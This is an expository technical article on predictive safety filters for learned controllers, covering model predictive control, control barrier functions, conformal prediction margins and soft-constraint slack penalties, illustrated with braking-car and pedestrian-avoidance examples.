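# Conformal prediction and soft-constrained control barrier functions in predictive safety filters

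## How a predictive safety filter works and what can break it

A predictive safety filter (PSF) sits between a controller and the machine it steers. At every time step, the controller proposes an action, and the filter looks for a short trajectory that starts with this action and ends in a state from which the machine can stay safe indefinitely. If such a trajectory exists, the action passes unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the closest action that does start such a trajectory. Engineers mostly use these filters with machine-learned controllers, which often perform well but come without proof that they will, for example, keep a car from hitting a wall or a pan from getting hot enough to burn food.

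The guarantee depends on a correct model of the machine and on a planning problem that always has a solution. Both conditions fail in practice, and two extensions address these failures. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past prediction errors to set an error margin that holds with a chosen probability. Soft constraints let the planner break a safety limit for a penalty, so that it always returns some action. The two extensions partly conflict, because a wider margin makes the planning problem harder to solve, while a soft constraint keeps it solvable by giving up the certainty of staying within the limit.

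### The planning problem

The nominal controller is the controller that the safety filter supervises. It is often a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of research and tabulates the guarantees that each family of methods provides. It lists no guarantees for reinforcement learning without a model of the system.

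Safety trained into a controller holds only for that controller, and often only for one task. A filter handles safety separately from performance. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) proposed a filter that would let any reinforcement learning algorithm run as though the system had no constraints. They add that the same filter could protect a student driver.

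Let $x_k$ be the state of the system at time step $k$ (for a car, its position and speed) and $u_k$ the input (steering and braking). A model $f$ predicts the next state, $x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k)$. Inputs must lie in a set $\mathbb U$ of physically possible values, and states must lie in a set $\mathbb X$ of values that meet the safety requirements.

A state can satisfy every constraint even when a later violation is unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s one metre from a wall has not yet crashed, but no input can stop it in time. Safety guarantees therefore use invariant sets, which are sets of states that the system never leaves under a given control law. If an invariant set lies inside $\mathbb X$, a system that starts in it satisfies the constraints forever. Large invariant sets are very hard to compute for nonlinear systems, but a PSF needs only a small one because it plans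 a trajectory that ends in that set.

The planning comes from model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller computes a sequence of $N$ inputs at every time step, applies the first one and then plans again from the new state. An ordinary MPC controller plans to do a task well. The filter plans only to stay safe, which Wabersich and Zeilinger describe as generally the easier problem. With $u_{\text{nom}}$ for the input that the nominal controller proposes, the filter solves

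$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_{0|k},\dots,u_{N-1|k}}\quad & \lVert u_{0|k}-u_{\text{nom}}\rVert\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_{0|k}=x_k,\\
& u_{i|k}\in\mathbb U,\quad x_{i|k}\in\mathbb X, && i=0,\dots,N-1,\\
& x_{i+1|k}=f(x_{i|k},u_{i|k}), && i=0,\dots,N-1,\\
& x_{N|k}\in\mathcal S_f .
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x_{i|k}$ is the predicted state $i$ steps ahead in the plan made at time $k$. The objective includes only the first input because only that input reaches the machine. The remaining inputs form a backup plan that serves only to show that a way to safety exists. If the objective reaches zero, the filter passes the proposed input on unchanged.

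The last line contains the terminal set $\mathcal S_f$, an invariant subset of $\mathbb X$. A control law $\kappa_f$ keeps the system inside this set using admissible inputs. For a car, the set can simply be the states in which the car stands still on free road. Without this line, the planner could return a trajectory that is safe for $N$ steps and crashes on the next.

### Why a solvable problem stays solvable

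The terminal set gives the filter a property called recursive feasibility: if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. The proof constructs the next solution from the old one. Suppose that at time $k$ the optimal inputs are $u^*_{0|k},\dots,u^*_{N-1|k}$ and the predicted states are $x^*_{0|k},\dots,x^*_{N|k}$. The filter applies $u^*_{0|k}$, and if the model is correct the system arrives exactly at $x^*_{1|k}$. Now drop the first input from the old plan, shift the others forward by one step and append the input that the terminal control law prescribes at the end:

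$$
u^*_{1|k},\;\dots,\;u^*_{N-1|k},\;\kappa_f(x^*_{N|k}).
$$

This sequence takes the system through $x^*_{1|k},\dots,x^*_{N|k}$ and on to one new state, $f(x^*_{N|k},\kappa_f(x^*_{N|k}))$. The states up to $x^*_{N-1|k}$ met the constraints in the old plan. The state $x^*_{N|k}$ lies in $\mathcal S_f$ and therefore in $\mathbb X$. The new final state lies in $\mathcal S_f$ because that set is invariant under $\kappa_f$. All inputs are also admissible, so the shifted plan satisfies every constraint at time $k+1$. Its first input may be far from the one the nominal controller proposes next, but the plan proves that the filter's optimization problem has a feasible solution. Repeating the argument proves the same for all future steps.

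The set of all states from which the problem has a solution is therefore invariant under the filter. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, call it an implicitly defined safe set because nobody has to compute it. It is usually far larger than $\mathcal S_f$, and a longer horizon enlarges it.

In the original 2018 paper, the terminal control law only has to keep the system within $\mathbb X$, not necessarily within $\mathcal S_f$. This makes a terminal set easier to find, but it breaks the last step of the proof, so the full problem can have a solution at one step and none at the next. When that happens, the algorithm shortens the horizon to $N-1$, for which the tail of the old plan is always a solution, then to $N-2$, and so on. If no new full-length plan is found along the way, the system follows the old plan into the terminal set, where the terminal control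 law takes over.

Both versions of the argument assume that the system moves exactly as the model predicts. They also guarantee only safety, so a filter can satisfy them while the machine makes no progress on its task. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, simulated a car that could park in any of four places, with one learned policy for each place. In 50 of their 100 scenarios, a wall blocked the side of the lot that the policies initially preferred. A conventional filter that followed the preferred manoeuvre never reached a parking place in these 50 runs, even with its longer horizon of two seconds. In the episode they illustrate, the car stopped near the wall and stayed there. Their filter instead considers all four manoeuvres, by maximizing the likelihood of the plan under a weighted mixture of them. It reached a goal without a collision in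 99 of the 100 scenarios. Its planning problem omits the terminal set, so the proof above does not cover it. The omission matters less than it would for a real car, because the simulated car reaches any commanded speed, including zero, within a tenth of a second.

### A car in front of an obstacle

Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 2 seconds and $10^2/(2\cdot 5)=10$ metres to stop. An obstacle is 12 metres ahead, and the nominal controller would keep the speed constant. The filter plans 30 steps of 0.1 seconds each. Its terminal set contains every state in which the car is stationary and has not reached the obstacle.

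In the first step, the proposed input uses up one metre. That leaves 11 metres for a stop that takes 10, so a backup plan exists and the filter accepts the proposal. The same happens in the second step, which leaves exactly 10 metres. In the third step, another metre at constant speed would leave 9, and no sequence of inputs could then stop the car in time. Full braking is the only first input that still belongs to a safe plan, so the filter applies it. From then on, the shifted plan from the proof is to keep braking until the car stops and then stand still.

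A horizon that is too short makes a filter needlessly strict. With only 20 steps, a car at 10 m/s can stop within the plan only if it brakes fully from the first step, so the filter would have intervened immediately, whether at 12 metres or at 200.

### Barrier functions as a one-step alternative

A control barrier function (CBF) allows a filter to look just one step ahead. It is a function $b$ of the state whose sign marks the safe set, $\mathcal S=\{x : b(x)\ge 0\}$. In the discrete-time form that Schoellig and colleagues give, there must be an admissible input at every safe state for which

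$$
b(f(x,u))-b(x)\;\ge\;-\alpha(b(x)),
$$

where $\alpha$ is a continuous, strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$ and $\alpha(r)\le r$. Moving $b(x)$ to the right-hand side shows why this suffices: the next value of $b$ is at least $b(x)-\alpha(b(x))$, which is never negative when $b(x)$ is not. The system therefore cannot leave $\mathcal S$. The corresponding filter solves

$$
\min_{u\in\mathbb U}\ \lVert u-u_{\text{nom}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad b(f(x,u))-b(x)\ge-\alpha(b(x)).
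$$

A common choice is $\alpha(r)=\gamma r$ with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that the safety margin can shrink by at most a fraction $\gamma$ in one step. For the car, with distance $d$ to the obstacle and speed $v$, a suitable function is $b=d-v^2/10$, the distance that would remain after full braking. At 12 metres and 10 m/s, $b$ equals 2. With $\gamma=0.5$, it may fall to 1 in the first step, so the car can keep its speed. In the second step it may fall only to 0.5, but constant speed would take it to 0, so the filter brakes at about 2.5 m/s². The PSF started braking one step later and had to use full force. With $\gamma=1$, the barrier filter would brake as late as the PSF.

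A barrier filter needs little computation to run, but someone has to find $b$ first. For a car on a straight road, $b$ follows from school physics. For most nonlinear systems, it is difficult to find, and the resulting safe set is smaller than necessary. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, an older method, computes the largest possible safe set by working backwards from the states that violate constraints. It uses a grid over all states, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Wabersich and Zeilinger put the practical limit of such safe-set computations at three or four variables, and had already run their predictive filter on a simulated quadrotor with twelve. In exchange, the PSF needs more computation while the machine is running, because it has to solve a planning problem with $N$ stages at every step. For nonlinear dynamics that problem is also nonconvex,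 so a solver may return a solution that is only locally optimal.

Schoellig and colleagues treat all three methods as one family whose members differ in how they represent the safe set. They demonstrated a barrier filter while training a reinforcement learning agent to swing up a pole on a cart and keep the cart between two positions. With the filter, the agent stayed within these limits and reached high rewards after fewer trials than an agent without one.

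Papers use different sign conventions for barrier functions. Schoellig and colleagues mark safe states by $b\ge 0$, while Wabersich and Zeilinger mark them by $h\le 0$. Setting $h=-b$ translates the sets from one convention to the other, and copying an inequality without changing the sign labels dangerous states as safe. The two versions also place different conditions on the barrier function. In the version with $h\le 0$, some input must keep $h$ at or below zero inside the safe set, and outside the safe set some input must reduce $h$ by a positive amount $\Delta h(x)$. This requirement on unsafe states makes recovery from infeasible states possible.

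### Three ways to lose the guarantee

On a wet road the same car may manage only 4 m/s². It then needs $10^2/(2\cdot 4)=12.5$ metres to stop, but the obstacle is 12 metres away. If the model accounts for the wet surface, no sequence of inputs satisfies the hard constraints, so the filter has no input to apply.

A model that still assumes a dry road fails later and less visibly. The filter accepts the state at 12 metres, lets the car roll to 10 metres and then brakes fully. A tenth of a second later the car is travelling at 9.6 m/s with 9.02 metres left, but stopping would take 9.22 metres even on a dry road, so this problem has no solution either. If the car keeps braking as hard as the road allows, it hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s.

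Unmodelled disturbances and bad initial states are the most direct cause of such failures. A gust of wind or a patch of ice pushes the system to a state outside the feasible set, or someone switches the filter on when the system is already there. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) names unmodelled dynamics and sensor noise as frequent reasons why hard constraints lead to infeasible problems in practice. The standard defence is constraint tightening, which makes the constraints in the plan stricter than the real ones, increasingly so for later steps. In the 2018 filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger, a constraint of the form $a^\top x\le 1$ becomes $a^\top x\le 1-\epsilon_i$ at step $i$ of the plan, with

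$$
\epsilon_i=\epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}^{\,i}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}} .
$$

The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback can correct a deviation from the plan, and $\epsilon$ has to be large enough to cover the errors that can occur. With $\sqrt\rho=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the constraint shrinks by 1% at the first step and by 6.5% at the tenth, and never by more than 10%. This tightening restores recursive feasibility with a given probability if all model errors stay within a known set with that probability. The designer has to supply the set, and if a disturbance is larger than anticipated, the optimization can again become infeasible.

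Errors in a learned model are harder to bound in this way, because a neural network can be wrong about something its designers did not think to measure. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 °C. The filter relied on a world model, a network that compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how that state will evolve. When the model had only colour images, the filter failed to prevent overheating in 85% of trials. With an infrared camera as well, it succeeded in all 20. In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle full of rice while the model's predictions were recorded, with no filter intervening. The colour-only model gave a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half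 of the movements that ended in a spill. Neither set-up solves the optimization problem given above, but both depend on predictions as a PSF does, and an overly optimistic prediction can keep a filter from intervening when it should.

Other agents whose motion is unknown make the constraints themselves uncertain. If the obstacle is a pedestrian, the set $\mathbb X$ changes from step to step in a way that no model of the car describes, so the filter needs a forecast of the pedestrian's path over the whole horizon. Treating the forecast as certain is dangerous, while preparing for every possible path is safe but quickly becomes impractical. In the two seconds that the car needs to stop, a person walking at 1.5 m/s can end up anywhere in a circle with a three-metre radius, and in a crowd these circles may cover the whole road.

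### Split conformal prediction

A predictive safety filter needs a bound on how wrong its predictions can be, whether the errors come from disturbances, learned models or pedestrians' movements. Engineers have usually assumed such a bound or derived it from a probability model that might be wrong. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed from the late 1990s, computes the bound from data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the general theory, and *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents it for control engineers.

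The most widely used version in control is split conformal prediction. It divides the data into a part for training the predictor and a separate part, the calibration set, for measuring its errors. For each of the $n$ calibration examples one computes a nonconformity score, a number that says how wrong the prediction was. With a predicted position $\hat y$ and an actual position $y$, the usual score is the distance $\lVert y-\hat y\rVert$. Then one chooses an error rate $\alpha$, sorts the scores and takes as radius $q$ the

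$$
\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil\text{-th smallest score},
$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The prediction region for a new case consists of all outcomes within distance $q$ of the new prediction. With 19 scores and $\alpha=0.1$, the formula gives $20\times 0.9=18$, so the radius is the 18th smallest score.

The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration examples and the new example does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking of all scores. It therefore falls at or below the 18th smallest of the 19 calibration scores with probability $18/20$, or exactly 90%. This coverage, the probability that the region contains the outcome, does not depend on how good the predictor is, but a bad predictor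 produces large scores and hence a large radius.

The formula also determines how much data a given confidence level requires. With eight scores and $\alpha=0.1$, the radius would be the ninth smallest score, which does not exist, so the radius becomes infinite. Coverage of 90% requires at least nine scores, and 99% requires at least 99. A failure rate of one in a million requires about a million calibration examples, which rules out small error rates for most physical experiments.

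Lindemann and colleagues use such a radius $q$ in a planning problem. A simulated robot has to come within 0.6 of two locations at fixed times, with a probability of at least 95%, and it knows the locations only from noisy sensors. The score is the larger of the two sensor errors. The planner requires the robot to pass within $0.6-q$ of each measured location, rather than within 0.6. By the triangle inequality, the robot then comes within 0.6 of the true locations whenever both errors are at most $q$. Across 500 repetitions, both errors were at most $q$ in 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of cases for calibration sets of 100, 500 and 1,000. The larger of two errors is the simplest example of a score that covers several predictions at once, and regions over several time steps will need such a score.

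The 95% in this example is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the collection of calibration data, so a particular calibration set can give lower coverage. For independent data without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the distribution of the coverage from a single calibration set. With 19 scores and $\alpha=0.1$, it is a Beta distribution with parameters 18 and 2. Its mean is 90%, but about one calibration set in twelve gives coverage below 80%. With 999 scores, the standard deviation of the coverage shrinks from 6.5 percentage points to about one. A user who needs assurance about a particular calibration set can choose a slightly larger radius, using the correction formulas from Lindemann and colleagues.

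Coverage also averages over situations, which is the more serious limitation for a safety filter. Suppose that 80% of a car's journeys take place on dry roads and 20% on wet ones. A region that contains the outcome every time on dry roads and half of the time on wet roads has a coverage of $0.8\times 1+0.2\times 0.5=0.9$. This meets a 90% target, but all the misses occur on wet roads, where driving is more dangerous. If there are only a few distinct situations, calibrating separately for each solves the problem, provided there is enough data for every one. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that coverage in each individual situation cannot be guaranteed without further assumptions. A state that varies continuously, such as a car's speed, never repeats exactly, so no amount of data provides a calibration set for one particular value.

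Exchangeability is easily violated in control. Braking tests on dry roads don't reliably predict braking on wet ones, and errors in a simulator may not resemble errors on the real machine. A filter can also undermine its own calibration, because it changes what the machine does and so may lead it to states that differ from those in the calibration data.

### When the margin is too large

A calibrated margin protects the braking car only if there is room for it. Suppose engineers make 19 test stops from 10 m/s and record how much each stopping distance differs from the predicted 10 metres. If the 18th smallest error is 1.5 metres, the filter plans for a stopping distance of 11.5 metres, and an obstacle at 12 metres is still acceptable. If that error is 2.5 metres, the filter plans for 12.5 metres, and the problem has no solution, just as on the wet road. The car may well still stop in time,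 since most of the recorded errors were smaller, but the filter can no longer certify that it will.

A slack variable is a nonnegative number $\varepsilon$ that loosens a constraint from $c(x)\le 0$ to $c(x)\le\varepsilon$. A constraint loosened this way is called a soft constraint. The planner may violate the original constraint, but a penalty on $\varepsilon$ in the objective discourages it from doing so.

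When the car on the wet road is 12 metres from the obstacle, the softened problem has a solution with half a metre of slack. With suitable penalty weights, that solution is full braking, because braking less would require more slack. The car stops with half a metre to spare if the limit in the plan is a metre in front of the real obstacle, but hits the obstacle at 2 m/s if the limit is the obstacle itself.

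## Slack in a one-step barrier filter for a vehicle

Slack is simplest to study in a one-step barrier filter, because the filter can have a single safety constraint and therefore a single slack variable per time step. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) uses such a filter to keep a simulated car away from pedestrians. The nominal controller uses MPC to follow a reference path. The filter changes the controller's commands when the car gets too close to a pedestrian, and a monitor switches to a stricter filter when the safety margin has been too small too often.

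### The relaxed barrier condition

The barrier function $b(x)$ is the distance between car and pedestrian minus 3 metres. Chang and colleagues use the continuous-time form of the barrier condition, in which $b$ may fall no faster than at the rate $\kappa b$, for a constant $\kappa>0$. With $\dot b(x,u)$ for the rate at which $b$ changes under input $u$, they define the residual

$$
r(x,u)=\dot b(x,u)+\kappa\, b(x).
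$$

An input meets the barrier condition if its residual is at least zero. The relaxed filter adds a slack variable $\nu$ with a quadratic penalty:

$$
\min_{u\in\mathbb U,\ \nu\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert u-u_{\text{nom}}\rVert^2+\rho\,\nu^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad r(x,u)\ge-\nu .
$$

In the experiments, $\kappa$ is 1. At 5 metres from a standing pedestrian, $b$ equals 2, so the car may approach at up to 2 m/s. A slack of 0.5 raises this to 2.5 m/s. Since $\nu$ has no upper limit, the problem has a solution for every state.

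### Quadratic and linear penalties

Suppose the proposed input misses the barrier condition by $d$, and each unit of correction to the input raises the residual by one unit. If the filter allows a slack of $s$, it still has to correct the input by $d-s$. Leaving out the factor ½, it minimizes

$$
(d-s)^2+\rho s^2 .
$$

Setting the derivative $-2(d-s)+2\rho s$ to zero gives $s=d/(1+\rho)$. (With the factor ½, the result is $d/(1+2\rho)$.) This slack is positive for every finite $\rho$, even when the filter could have met the hard constraint, because $\rho s^2$ is flat at zero, so a small violation adds almost no penalty but noticeably reduces the correction.

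A linear penalty has a positive slope at zero. Minimizing $(d-s)^2+\rho s$ gives

$$
s=\max(0,\ d-\rho/2),
$$

which is exactly zero once $\rho\ge 2d$. For $d=1$, the two penalties give the following slack:

| Weight ρ | Slack with quadratic penalty | Slack with linear penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0 |

A penalty is exact if the filter uses slack only when it cannot meet all the hard constraints. *ElastiQP* (Morton, Arrizabalaga and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for quadratic programs, which most barrier filters solve. The linear weight on each constraint must exceed that constraint's Lagrange multiplier in the hard problem. The multiplier is the rate at which the optimal cost would fall if the constraint were loosened, and in the example above it is $2d$.

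The multiplier varies with the state. If a unit of correction raises the residual by $g$ instead of 1, the multiplier becomes $2d/g^2$, and the slack under a quadratic penalty becomes $d/(1+\rho g^2)$. For the braking car from the previous section, 11 metres from the obstacle, $d$ is 0.5 metres and $g$ is about 0.2 metres per m/s², so the hard filter brakes at about 2.5 m/s². With a quadratic penalty of weight 100, the car brakes at only about 2 m/s², leaving 0.1 metres of slack, although its brakes can deliver 5 m/s². With a linear penalty, a weight of 30 is enough to restore the full 2.5 m/s².

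A designer therefore has to choose a weight without knowing the multipliers. Morton and colleagues found that the multipliers were often below 1 in their robot control problems, and recommend a weight of around 1,000. Weights above about $10^8$ start to cause numerical problems. Engineers often combine linear and quadratic penalties, as Schoellig and colleagues describe, so that the linear term keeps the penalty exact and the quadratic term discourages large violations.

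*Time-Varying Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety in Unmapped and Dynamic Environments* (2024) describes how the result approaches the hard filter's as the quadratic weight grows, except in states where the problem has no solution without slack. At any finite weight, however, positive slack does not prove that the hard problem is infeasible. Take $d=1$ and a quadratic penalty with $\rho=1$, so that the filter corrects the input by 0.5 and uses 0.5 of slack. It does so whether the actuator can correct by at most 0.6, which makes the hard constraint infeasible, or by up to 2, which is more than enough to meet it. An exact linear penalty would give a slack of 0.4 in the first case and zero in the second.

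Some filters use slack even though their optimization problem always has a solution without it. *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026) models robots that move at exactly the commanded velocity, so standing still satisfies every constraint from any safe state. Slack in such a filter only affects how the robots behave near a boundary.

### Slack and invariance

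The car's computer updates its command at intervals of length $T$ and holds it constant in between. Chang and colleagues show that the barrier value then obeys

$$
b_{k+1}\ \ge\ \mu\, b_k+c\,r_k,\qquad \mu=e^{-\kappa T},\quad c=\frac{1-\mu}{\kappa},
$$

where $r_k$ is the smallest residual during the interval. If $r_k$ is never negative, $b$ stays at or above zero and the safe set is invariant. With slack, the residual can be as low as $-\nu$, so the bound becomes $b_{k+1}\ge\mu b_k-c\nu$. A car with plenty of room remains safe after such a step, but a car at the boundary may cross it. If the slack persists at a constant value, $b$ can sink towards $-\nu/\kappa$. For $\kappa=1$, a lasting slack of 0.2 m/s can cost 20 centimetres of the 3-metre distance.

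The invariance proof therefore applies only while the slack is zero. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) makes the same point about programs that also relax a stability condition, where slack guarantees that a solution exists but not that the resulting input is safe.

One can also multiply the slack by the barrier value, as in *A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints* (2024), so that the constraint becomes $r(x,u)+s\,b(x)\ge 0$. The extra term disappears at $b=0$, so the filter can let the system approach the boundary faster but cannot let it cross. The designer therefore has to make sure that a suitable input exists at every point of the boundary.

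### A budget for bad steps

Chang and colleagues keep the additive slack and limit how often the safety margin may run low. They describe both $\nu$ and the residual as signals for balancing performance and safety, but their monitor tests only the residual, counting a step as bad if $r_k<\delta$ for a chosen margin $\delta>0$. Every step with positive slack is therefore bad, as is any step without slack whose residual is between 0 and $\delta$.

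The aim is to have at most $M$ bad steps among the last $W$. Suppose each good step has a residual of at least $\delta$ and each bad step one of at least $-\bar\nu$. The factor $\mu$ shrinks the contribution of older steps, so the worst case is that all the bad steps come last. Adding up the contributions in that order shows that a window that starts with $b\ge 0$ also ends with $b\ge 0$ if

$$
\bar\nu\ \le\ \frac{\mu^M\,(1-\mu^{W-M})}{1-\mu^M}\;\delta .
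$$

With $W=5$, $M=1$ and $\delta=1$, Chang and colleagues obtain $\bar\nu=3.8$, which corresponds to 50 updates per second. The limit is just under four because four good steps must offset one bad step, and their contributions decay slightly.

This certificate covers only the ends of windows, so $b$ can be negative in between. At 50 updates per second, a single step with the full slack of 3.8 can take $b$ from zero to about −8 centimetres. The certificate also depends on two conditions that the filters do not enforce. The residual must be at least $-\bar\nu$ at every step, but the relaxed filter puts no upper limit on its slack, and adding one could make the problem infeasible again. Each window must also contain at most $M$ bad steps, but the stricter filter does not force the residual to reach $\delta$ after the monitor switches to it.

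To account for errors in the measured positions, the stricter filter samples 10 possible positions of the car and 10 of the pedestrian, which makes 100 pairs. It uses the negative residual as the loss and limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst 5% of pairs. In its general form, it also requires a residual of at least $-\nu$ for every pair, including the worst one. This makes the CVaR limit redundant, because the average of the five largest losses cannot exceed the largest.

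Chang and colleagues tested two rules for switching to it. The quality trigger switches as soon as the number of bad steps reaches $M$. The feasibility trigger also waits until the solver reports that the relaxed problem is infeasible.

### Results with pedestrians

The tests comprised 1,500 simulated runs in which one, two or three pedestrians crossed the car's path. The reference path came from a GPS recording of an experimental vehicle. The pedestrians' positions were uncertain within a square that extended 1 to 5 metres in each direction from the measured point. A run counted as a success if the car always stayed more than 2.8 metres from every pedestrian. The 300 runs with the largest uncertainty gave these results:

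| Filter | Success rate | Mean closest distance | Mean deviation from path | Steps reported infeasible | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed barrier filter | 67% | 6.3 m | 3.9 m | 11.9% | 22 ms |
| CVaR filter without slack | 98% | 11.3 m | 4.2 m | 15.2% | 56 ms |
| CVaR filter with slack | 97% | 12.0 m | 4.3 m | 15.3% | 75 ms |
| CVaR filter with adaptive confidence level | 84% | 7.3 m | 5.0 m | 17.8% | 77 ms |
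| Switching, feasibility trigger | 94% | 7.1 m | 3.2 m | 15.8% | 24 ms |
| Switching, quality trigger | 96% | 8.3 m | 3.6 m | 16.1% | 26 ms |

All columns except the success rate are averages over successful runs only. This makes the relaxed filter look better than it is, because its failures do not lower its mean distance.

Slack is probably not the main reason the relaxed filter failed in a third of the runs, since the CVaR filter did about equally well with and without it. The relaxed filter differs in treating a pedestrian's measured position as the true one. Even with zero slack, it only keeps the car 3 metres from the measured position, which gives little protection when the measurement is off by several metres.

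Switching recovered most of the lost safety and added little computation. In a second set of 300 runs, which varied $\delta$, the stricter filter was active in about 1% of steps with the feasibility trigger and just under 3% with the quality trigger. The quality trigger had the higher success rate for every $\delta$ tested, but with 300 runs, a lead of two percentage points like the one in the table could be due to chance.

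The infeasibility reports are harder to explain, because slack guarantees that the relaxed problem has a solution. The solver still has to find it in time, however, and Chang and colleagues note that at 20 to 50 updates per second, a solver often returns the same "infeasible" status when it has only stopped before finding the optimum. Morton and colleagues built a solver for softened problems that averaged less than 0.2 milliseconds for a simulated humanoid robot with conflicting constraints. A widely used solver for hard constraints, started from its previous solution, took more than 90 milliseconds to report that the same problems were infeasible.

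### Minimizing the slack first

The relaxed filter optimizes input and slack together, so it can give up a little safety for a smaller correction. *A relaxation technique to ensure feasibility in stochastic control* (2016) separates the two decisions. A first optimization finds the smallest relaxation that makes the constraints feasible, and a second optimizes performance with that relaxation fixed.

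With $d=1$ and an actuator that can correct by at most 0.6, the first optimization returns a slack of 0.4, and the second must use the full correction of 0.6. If the actuator can correct by 2, the slack is zero and the correction is 1. Positive slack now proves that the hard problem is infeasible, and its size shows by how much. This method also has no weight $\rho$ to tune. Its drawbacks are a second optimization at every step and less gentle behaviour, since the filter will make any correction within the actuator's limits to avoid even a tiny violation. With a single constraint, an exact linear penalty gives the same result in one optimization. Wabersich and Zeilinger also minimize slack first, but over a whole planning horizon.

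### Conflicting constraints

With several soft constraints, the penalty also determines which ones are violated. Morton and colleagues tightened one constraint of their simulated humanoid until it conflicted with the others. Their solver, which uses linear penalties, violated one constraint. Two solvers with quadratic relaxations violated 28 and 29, because spreading a violation over many constraints makes the sum of squares smaller. In a safety filter, a quadratic penalty could therefore break many limits slightly when breaking one would be enough.

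Weighting constraints differently can shift violations towards the less important ones. Morton and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a corner and an obstacle moving towards it. The robot collides with the obstacle if the walls have the higher weight, and crosses a wall if the obstacle does. However, a higher weight does not give a constraint strict priority, because a large enough reduction in other violations can outweigh it. Suppose a wall constraint has weight 10 and a task constraint has weight 1. If moving 1 centimetre past the wall reduces the task error by 20 centimetres, the total penalty falls from 20 to 10, so the optimizer crosses the wall. If the wall had strict priority, the robot would stay behind it however large the task error became.

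Quan, Jeddi and colleagues (2025), in *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems*, compared strict priorities with penalty weights for relaxing constraints as a car approaches a crosswalk. The collision constraint was always hard. With priorities, the controller could relax the limit on how abruptly braking builds up, then the limit on braking itself if necessary. After 2.5 seconds, a pedestrian turned out to be 1 metre closer than predicted. Relaxing the first limit was not enough, so the controller relaxed both until about 3.6 seconds, and the car stopped without a collision. With penalty weights, one setting gave similar behaviour, while another relaxed mainly the braking limit. Quan and colleagues conclude that tuning the weights cannot guarantee a strict order and becomes harder with every additional slack variable.

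Their controller also minimizes the relaxation before choosing the inputs. Because this takes time, they trained a neural network to predict the relaxation. The problem can still be infeasible because one constraint stays hard, and the algorithm reports a failure if no permitted relaxation is enough.

Barrier filters have long used a fixed priority of this kind. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016), the barrier condition is hard and only the condition that steers the system to its target has slack. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a filter designed to avoid large corrections later. A neural network estimates the cost of future corrections, and only the constraint based on this estimate is soft. In a simulated collision-avoidance task, the total correction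 effort fell by about half. The safety guarantee does not depend on the network's accuracy, but it requires every safe state to have an admissible input that meets the barrier condition.

### Barriers that account for input limits

Whether such an input exists depends largely on the barrier function. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) lists feasibility under hard constraints as an open problem for barrier methods. A common cause of infeasibility is a barrier based only on distance, like the one Chang and colleagues use. Such a barrier ignores speed and orientation, two of the factors that can make a collision unavoidable according to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026).

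Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learn a barrier function that takes these limits into account. Let $\ell(x)$ be the distance to the edge of the obstacle. Their method builds on the recursion

$$
B(x_t)=\min\Big\{\ell(x_t),\ \max_{u\in\mathbb U}B(x_{t+1})\Big\},
$$

so the value of a state is the smallest clearance along the best path still open to the vehicle. The recursion implies that $\max_u B(x_{t+1})\ge B(x_t)$. From every state with $B\ge 0$, some admissible input therefore keeps $B$ from falling at all, and this input meets the hard barrier condition with zero slack.

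One test vehicle moves at a constant 0.6 units per second and turns at no more than 1 radian per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 0.6. The obstacle is a disc with a radius of 0.2. A vehicle heading straight for the centre has to start turning at least $\sqrt{0.8^2-0.6^2}\approx 0.53$ from it, or 0.33 from the edge. A barrier based on distance would label closer head-on states as safe, although no admissible input can prevent a collision from there. The recursion gives these states a negative value.

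In practice, the method is approximate because Tayal and colleagues train a neural network on recorded data without a model of the vehicle. The data contain only some of the possible inputs, so the training gives more weight to the best recorded outcomes instead of maximizing over all inputs. A second network learns the vehicle's dynamics for use in the filter. The filter has a slack variable with a quadratic penalty. Tayal and colleagues report that the slack stayed close to zero throughout their experiments, which they attribute to including the input limits in the learning problem.

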